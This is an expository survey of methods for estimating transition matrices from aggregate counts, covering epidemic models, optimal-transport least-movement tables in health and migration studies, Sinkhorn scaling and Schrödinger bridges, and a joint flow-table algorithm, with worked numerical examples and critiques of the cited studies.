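In an epidemic, the chance of falling ill depends on how many people are already infected, so the transition matrix changes from day to day with the counts. In the standard model, people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered and immune. Elliott and Gourieroux (2020), in *Uncertainty on the Reproduction Ratio in the SIR Model*, show that complete daily counts then determine the number of infections and recoveries, because nobody can enter the susceptible group or leave the recovered group. If the susceptible total falls from 1,000 to 970 while the recovered total rises from 0 to 15, there were exactly 30 infections and 15 recoveries. If recovered people could catch the disease again, the totals would no longer determine these flows.

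Organisms that pass through life stages in a fixed order have a similar structure. *Composite likelihood for aggregate data from clustered multistate processes under intermittent observation* presents a method for counts of organisms that researchers cannot tell apart. The correspondence between counts and transitions is no longer exact if an organism dies or passes through two stages between counts.

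The estimates have chance error even when the flows are known exactly. Elliott and Gourieroux simulate a city of three million with 50 people infected at first. Each infected person recovers with probability 0.07 a day and at the start infects about 0.1 others a day, so the reproduction ratio, the average number of people one infected person infects, is about 1.4. If the number infected stayed near 50 for ten days, there would be about 50 infections and 35 recoveries, and the estimated ratio would have a standard error of about 0.3, too large to be sure that the epidemic is growing.

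Demographers sometimes have records of moves but not of the time people spent at risk of making them. A registry may list a year's marriages and divorces without showing how long each person was single or married. Gill (1985), in *On Estimating Transition Intensities of a Markov Process with Aggregate Data*, chose the rates whose expected numbers of moves equal the recorded ones. He proved that such rates always exist, and that they are unique when there are two states or when nobody moves backward. The usual shortcut estimates the time at risk by averaging the counts at the start and end of the year. The resulting rates do not converge on the true ones, but their bias is usually small compared with the chance error.

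Infections without symptoms are harder, because they are missing from both the counts and the flows. Gourieroux and Jasiak therefore asked whether contagion could make up for the missing data. Their small model has susceptible, infected and dead people, and only the deaths are on record. Each day a susceptible person who does not die becomes infected with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(c_0 + c_1 s_2))),

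where s_2 is the share of infected people. This is a logit row like MacRae's, with the infected share as its covariate. The unknowns are c_0, c_1 and the two death rates. They show that the deaths follow a curved version of the earlier rule, count nine quantities that a long series would determine, and conclude that the four unknowns are over-identified, meaning that the data supply more than enough to fix them.

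That conclusion depends on the formula. If c_1 is zero, there is no contagion, and the model becomes a constant matrix without backward moves, which the deaths cannot determine. Any further information comes from the exact shape of the logistic curve. Early in an epidemic the infected share is tiny, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range. Deaths then grow by a nearly constant factor, so they determine the growth factor but not the number of infected people. For example, 1,000 infected people with 2 percent dying each day and 2,000 with 1 percent dying each day both produce 20 deaths a day, and with suitable infection rates the two epidemics grow equally fast. Later the curve bends enough to distinguish them, but another plausible formula for contagion would bend differently and give a different estimate of the number infected.

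Their application to France covers the 22 days from 16 March to 6 April 2020, at the start of the first lockdown. The model has five states because it separates detected from undetected infections and adds recovered people, and it has 13 unknown parameters. The data are the number of people in hospital, which stands in for detected infections, and total deaths from all causes. They avoided the official number of confirmed cases because it depended on who got tested.

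| 6 April 2020 | Estimate | Closest official count |
|---|---|---|
| Infected but undetected, against confirmed cases | 94,461 | 78,167 |
| Recovered, against patients discharged from hospital | 107,640 | 17,250 |

The estimated daily probabilities give reasons to doubt these figures. An undetected infected person has a 3.9 percent chance of entering the detected state each day and a 5.7 percent chance of recovering. Over the whole illness, that means about 39 percent of infected people go to hospital, which is hard to believe of a disease that many people carry without symptoms. If one in 25 went to hospital, the same admissions would imply about ten times as many infections. As in the example with 1,000 and 2,000 people, a larger number of infections can offset a less severe disease. The published probabilities for detected patients also add up to only 0.91 instead of 1, so at least one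 must be wrong.

The model projected that undetected infections would peak at more than 300,000 after about 98 days and take some 25 years to disappear. Gourieroux and Jasiak published a version of the study in the *Journal of Econometrics* in January 2023 and still dated the French analysis to 6 April 2020 in its abstract.

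## Matching successive counts by optimal transport

Most of the methods so far treat the transition matrix as the unknown. An analyst can instead look for each period's flow table and calculate the matrix from it afterwards. Take again the 1,000 farms whose number in state 1 fell from 600 to 550. If x farms stayed in state 1, the totals fix the rest of the table:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | Total |
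|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | x | 600 − x | 600 |
| From state 2 | 550 − x | x − 150 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

As before, x lies between 150 and 550. To choose x by optimal transport, the analyst sets a cost for each kind of move and finds the table with the lowest total cost, as a shipper would when sending goods from warehouses with known supplies to shops with known demands.

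If staying costs nothing and every move costs the same, the minimum-cost table has x = 550, so only 50 farms move. Dividing each row by its total gives a = 0.917 and b = 0. If the final state is instead independent of the starting state, x = 600 × 550/1,000 = 330, which gives a = b = 0.55, and 490 farms move. In the true table, x = 450 and 250 farms move.

### Least movement in health surveys

In *Estimating net transition probabilities from cross-sectional data with application to risk factors*, Van de Kassteele, Hoogenveen and colleagues (2012) applied the least-movement rule to data with no second date. They wanted the yearly probabilities of moving between classes of body mass index, but had only the share of each age group in each class. They treated people aged 41 as if they were the people aged 40 one year later, which is valid only if the transition probabilities for each age stay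 the same over time. They smoothed the shares across ages, then solved a transportation problem for each pair of successive ages. To measure uncertainty, they repeated the calculation on simulated shares. The resulting intervals cover sampling error but not the choice of costs, which the researchers call crucial.

The estimates are net transitions. For example, if 10 of 100 people of normal weight become overweight and 3 overweight people return to normal weight, the net transition is 7 percent from normal weight to overweight and zero in the other direction. This example comes from *Disparities in Early Transitions to Obesity in Contemporary Multi-Ethnic U.S. Populations* (Avery, Holliday and colleagues, 2016), which applied the method to 21,220 Americans aged 2 to 80.

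With more than two states, the costs also determine which route the method infers. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people have normal weight, 250 are overweight and 150 are obese, and that a year later the numbers are 580, 250 and 170. The change could have happened because 20 people went straight from normal weight to obesity, or because 20 people became overweight while 20 others, 8 percent of the overweight group, became obese. The second explanation takes twice as many moves, so it has the lower total cost only if a jump of two classes costs more than two moves of one class.

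Avery and colleagues set the costs at 0 for staying in the same class, 6 for moving one class and 17 for moving two, choosing these values by comparing their estimates with a study that had followed young adults for years. Since 17 is more than twice 6, the lowest-cost table moves no one two classes at once, and all net growth in obesity comes from people who were already overweight. One of the main findings, that a net 12.3 percent of overweight Mexican American boys aged two become obese within a year, therefore depends on costs fitted to adults as well as on the survey.

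Aryanpur, Khosravi and colleagues (2018) took the other route in *Estimating of Net Transition Probabilities in Triple Stages of Cigarette Consumption*, a study of 3,130 Iranian men. They estimated that no smoker under 40 quit, although the share of former smokers rose from under 1 percent at age 15 to more than 8 percent at 39. In their table, the added former smokers go directly from never having smoked to having quit, as if they had started and stopped within one year. At age 30, this happens to 5.9 of every 1,000 nonsmokers. Under costs that moved the same men through the smoking state, about 21 of every 1,000 smokers would have quit at that age. Aryanpur and colleagues concluded that the tendency to quit grows after 45, but the estimated absence of quitting before then comes from the costs.

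The data also contradict the assumption that successive ages show the same people growing older. The share of men who had never smoked rises from 57.8 percent at age 48 to 70.9 percent at 70, but it can rise within one generation only if smokers die sooner or forget that they smoked. More likely, the older men had smoked less all their lives, but the model treats the difference as smokers giving up.

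In a December 2011 blog post, a reviewer of the method wrote that it lacked a formal justification and suggested penalising large transition rates within a likelihood instead, but saw no clear way to set the size of the penalty. *Two horizons, one burden*, a study of childhood obesity in Kazakhstan, avoids transport costs by forbidding some moves, such as going from normal weight to obesity in one step, and solving the remaining equations. The study checks that the matrices reproduce the observed shares, but this does not test them, because they were solved from those shares.

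Van de Kassteele and colleagues warn that net transitions matter when a model is used to predict the effect of an intervention. In the two-state example, suppose a campaign halves the chance of moving from state 2 to state 1. The true number in state 1 after one period falls from 550 to 500. In the least-movement table nobody makes that move, so the predicted effect is zero. *Potential impact of reduced tobacco use on life and health expectancies*, a projection for Belgium, takes its rates of starting and quitting from net transitions of this kind.

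### Least movement between countries

Demographers have tested the least-movement rule more thoroughly, because some countries record migration. The United Nations publishes how many people born in each country live in each other country, at intervals of about five years. People cannot change their country of birth, so each birthplace has its own flow table, whose totals count the people born there who lived in each country at the two dates. Analysts first adjust these totals for births and deaths.

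Abel and Cohen (2019), in *Bilateral international migration flow estimates for 200 countries*, work through an invented example with four regions. Of the 360 people born in region B, 80 live in A, 180 in B, 10 in C and 90 in D at the first date. At the second date, the counts are 75, 225, 5 and 55. The least-movement table keeps as many people as possible in place, so 45 move, all of them back to B. If residence at the second date were independent of residence at the first, about 217 would move.

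In 2018 Jonathan Azose and Adrian Raftery took a weighted average of the two tables. They gave the least-movement table a weight of 0.87, which best matched estimates of migration within Europe from 2002 to 2008. In the example this gives about 67 movers. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that the method gives 67 to 87 million migrants worldwide in each five-year period from 1990 to 2015, compared with 34 to 46 million under least movement. Among the 1,000 farms, the same weight would give 107 movers, while a weight of 0.55 would give the true number, 250.

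Abel and Cohen compared estimates from six methods with flows reported by 45 mostly rich countries. The weighted average had the highest correlation with the reported flows between pairs of countries. But a correlation does not change if every estimate doubles, so this test cannot show whether 40 million or 80 million people moved. They used correlations because countries define a migrant differently, and two countries' reports of the same flow can disagree. In 2005 Germany counted 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland counted 12,300 departures to Germany.

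That comparison comes from *Deep learning four decades of human migration* (Gaskin and Abel, 2025), which adds more data instead of choosing among the tables that fit. The paper trains a neural network to predict yearly flows between 230 countries and regions from 18 covariates, including income, distance, conflict deaths and past migration. The training data combined the United Nations stocks with recorded flows from a few countries and estimates based on Facebook users' locations. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with flows withheld from training, against 0.95 for the flows used in training. On a further collection of recorded flows, the network clearly outperformed the stock-based methods. Where no flows are recorded, as in much of Africa, the estimates depend on relationships learned from other places, and the network's uncertainty about net migration was among the highest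 there.

### The most likely table given a prior matrix

A prior transition matrix can replace the costs. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1931 how a cloud of particles most probably moved, given the random motion it would normally follow and its observed distribution at two dates. The answer is now called a Schrödinger bridge. With a fixed set of states, it is the flow table that would most probably arise if individuals moved independently according to a prior matrix Q and happened to produce both observed totals. For a large population, it minimises

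Σ_i Σ_j N_ij ln[N_ij / (n_i Q(i,j))]

over all tables N with the right row and column totals, where n_i is the starting count of state i. This resembles the cross-entropy estimate described earlier, except that larger states count for more. The solution has the form

N_ij = u_i n_i Q(i,j) v_j,

so the analyst only has to find one factor for each row and one for each column.

The standard way to find them carries the name of Richard Sinkhorn, who published on it in 1964. The analyst multiplies each column by whatever makes its total right, then does the same for the rows, which upsets the columns slightly, and repeats. For the 1,000 farms and a prior of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the steps are:

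| Step | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 | Row totals | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior flows | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 | 600, 400 | 560, 440 |
| Scale columns to 550 and 450 | 471.4 | 122.7 | 78.6 | 327.3 | 594.2, 405.8 | 550, 450 |
| Scale rows to 600 and 400 | 476.1 | 123.9 | 77.4 | 322.6 | 600, 400 | 553.5, 446.5 |
| After many rounds | 473.9 | 126.1 | 76.1 | 323.9 | 600, 400 | 550, 450 |

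The result is a = 0.79 and b = 0.19. One full round reduced the error in the first column from 10 farms to 3.5, and later rounds reduce it by about the same factor.

Scaling a row or a column never changes the odds ratio, which is the product of the two staying flows divided by the product of the two moving flows. It is 480 × 320/(120 × 80) = 16 in the first line of the table and still 16 in the last. With two states, the whole table is determined by its totals, which come from the counts, and its odds ratio, which comes from the prior. An odds ratio of 1 gives the independent table, and as the ratio grows without limit, the table approaches the one with the least movement. The true table has an odds ratio of 9, so a prior of a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, which has the same odds ratio, recovers it exactly even though both of the prior's probabilities are wrong.

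With K states, the prior supplies (K − 1)² odds ratios, one for each unknown that the counts from a single transition leave undetermined. The prior also determines whether the estimate contains circular movement, like that of the three cell types in the earlier example, because scaling does not change the product of the flows around the circle in one direction divided by the product in the other. A prior that treats both directions alike therefore produces an estimate without circulation, even if the cells do circulate. *Beyond Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a similar result for positions that vary continuously. A Schrödinger bridge can only add a correction that is the gradient of some function, so it cannot create circulation that its reference motion lacks.

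The method suits cases where a good but old flow table exists. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) describes this situation in the United States, where the census supplied detailed migration tables every ten years and population estimates supplied net migration for the years between. Scaling an old table to recent totals keeps its odds ratios and updates the rest. *Inferring fine-grained migration patterns across the United States* (2025) uses the same scaling as its last step, alternately matching the county populations of two successive years. This step takes up to 3,000 rounds. Scaling is slow when a table is concentrated on its diagonal, which is probably the reason here, since nearly everyone stays in the same county from one year to the next.

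Pavía and Forcina object to using such a method without prior information. In voting studies, an approach that George Judge and two co-authors published in 2004 chooses the table nearest to a uniform one, which ignores voters' tendency to stay loyal to their party. It can also treat each polling station separately. In that case, more voters make the totals more precise, but the estimate converges to the table that the rule selects, which is generally not the true one. Pavía and Forcina's method avoids this by estimating one matrix for all stations.

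### One matrix and all the flow tables together

Mascherpa and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method estimates a flow table for every transition and, at the same time, the single matrix that plays the part of the prior for all of them. With N_ij(t) as the share of the population that goes from i to j in period t, the problem is to minimise

Σ_t Σ_i Σ_j N_ij(t) ln[N_ij(t) / (s_i(t) P(i,j))]

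subject to Σ_j N_ij(t) = s_i(t) and Σ_i N_ij(t) = s_j(t+1) for every period, with each row of P summing to 1. Each period's term measures how far its flow table is from the table that P would be expected to produce. The sum is 0 if one matrix reproduces all the totals exactly.

For given flow tables, the best P is the one obtained by adding the tables up and dividing each row by its total, just as an analyst would count observed transitions. The objective is convex in the tables and the matrix together. The algorithm alternates between the two:

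1. Begin with the independent table for each period.
2. Add the tables and divide each row by its total to get a matrix.
3. Scale the summed table by Sinkhorn's method to each period's totals, which gives new tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the summed table stops changing.

Mascherpa and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal solution, and that the gap between the objective and its optimal value is at most proportional to 1/k after k rounds. In their experiments, one scaling pass per round was enough, and problems with five states took seconds on a laptop.

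In the two-state case, if the only transition is from 0.60 to 0.55, every table that matches the totals makes the objective 0, so the algorithm stops at its starting tables, which give a = b = 0.55. A third count of 0.525 leaves a = 0.75 and b = 0.25 as the only solution, but by a rough calculation the algorithm takes more than a thousand rounds to bring a to 0.74. For the series 0.51, 0.505, 0.5025, where the changes are a tenth as large, it takes about a hundred times as many. Stopping too early therefore gives a matrix with too much movement.

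At the optimum, each period's table equals the summed table multiplied by one factor for each row and one for each column. The solution is unique if K of the periods' row-factor vectors, or K of their column-factor vectors, are linearly independent. If the summed table has no zeros, this condition is also necessary. It can hold only if there are at least as many transitions as states. When one matrix fits all the totals exactly, the row factors are the starting shares divided by their sums over all periods, so the condition becomes the familiar one that K of the periods' starting-share vectors must be linearly independent.

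When the fit is inexact, an analyst can check the condition only after solving the problem, and Mascherpa and colleagues leave open how it relates to the observed shares. A unique solution can also be uninformative. Suppose two districts both start at 0.60, and one ends at 0.54 and the other at 0.56. Because the starting shares are identical, the data do not determine a and b separately. Yet the column factors differ between the districts, so the condition holds, and the unique solution is a = b = 0.55.

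### The five-state simulations

Mascherpa and colleagues tested the method on a five-state matrix that earlier researchers had estimated from cell measurements. Twelve of its 25 entries are zero. They measured the error as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries, and averaged it over 30 repetitions.

The first experiment used 5 to 300 transitions, each starting from new, randomly chosen shares. With enough individuals to keep chance variation small, quadrupling the number of transitions roughly halved the error, which is the usual rate for independent observations.

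The second experiment followed one population for 40 to 2,000 successive transitions. With few transitions, 2 individuals sometimes failed to visit every state, and larger populations gave better estimates. With many transitions, 2 individuals gave better estimates than 100. The error with 100 individuals stopped falling, which Mascherpa and colleagues attribute to a large population settling into the steady state while a small one keeps fluctuating.

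Small populations also help more directly, because their totals leave less doubt about the flows. The totals for one individual record all its moves. With two individuals, the totals determine the flow table unless the two start in different states and end in different states. In the two-state population at its steady state, the flow table is therefore known exactly in 69 percent of periods.

In the run with 100 individuals, described earlier, the estimated steady state was right but many entries were wrong. The method estimated the 12 zero entries at between 0.04 and 0.12, and an entry of 0.02 at 0.11. With a random matrix that had no zeros, the error kept falling, though more slowly than with independent starting points. If an analyst knows which moves are impossible, the method can fix those entries at zero.

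Zeros are not the whole explanation, because the method overstates movement even when the true matrix has none. In a large population, each period's term in the objective is close to

(miss)² / 2V,

where the miss is the gap between the observed and predicted share and V is the variance that P implies for one individual's move. The normal approximation to the likelihood has the same term plus ½ log V, which penalises matrices that predict large chance variation. Without that penalty, the method can lower its objective by choosing a matrix with more movement and therefore a larger V. For the two-state population at its steady state, the effect can be calculated. However long the series of exact counts, the estimates approach a = 0.63 and b = 0.37, which implies that 37 percent of the population moves each period when the true figure is 25 percent. The simple likelihood of the 1960s does not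 have this bias, because its variance depends only on the predicted shares.

This fits the last experiment, which compared the method with the constrained least squares of the 1960s on the matrix without zeros. Optimal transport had the smaller error with few transitions and least squares with many. The advantage of least squares was largest for a single long series. With independent starting points, the two methods came closer together as the number of individuals grew. A pull towards even rows acts like a weak prior. It steadies an estimate based on a few noisy counts, but it only adds error when a long series of exact counts would be enough for least squares to recover the true matrix. Mascherpa and colleagues list a proof of consistency as future work, and the two-state calculation suggests that such a proof would have to assume varied starting shares as well as large populations.

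### A network with one unknown

*Estimating Graph Dynamics from Population Observations* (2026) reduces the number of unknowns instead of choosing among many matrices. Individuals move on a network whose links appear and disappear at random, and an observer sees only the number of individuals at each point at each date. Every pair of points is linked with the same probability p. An individual at a point with k links either stays or follows one of them, each with probability 1/(k + 1).

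When p is higher, individuals can go to more places, so successive counts at a point are less alike. The estimator calculates the covariance between successive counts and finds the p that would produce it. Because the model is symmetric, p alone determines every average transition probability, and the steady state causes no more difficulty than it did for Bernstein and Sheldon's formula. The estimate assumes that individuals have no preference for staying. If they did, successive counts would be more alike, and the estimated p would be too low.
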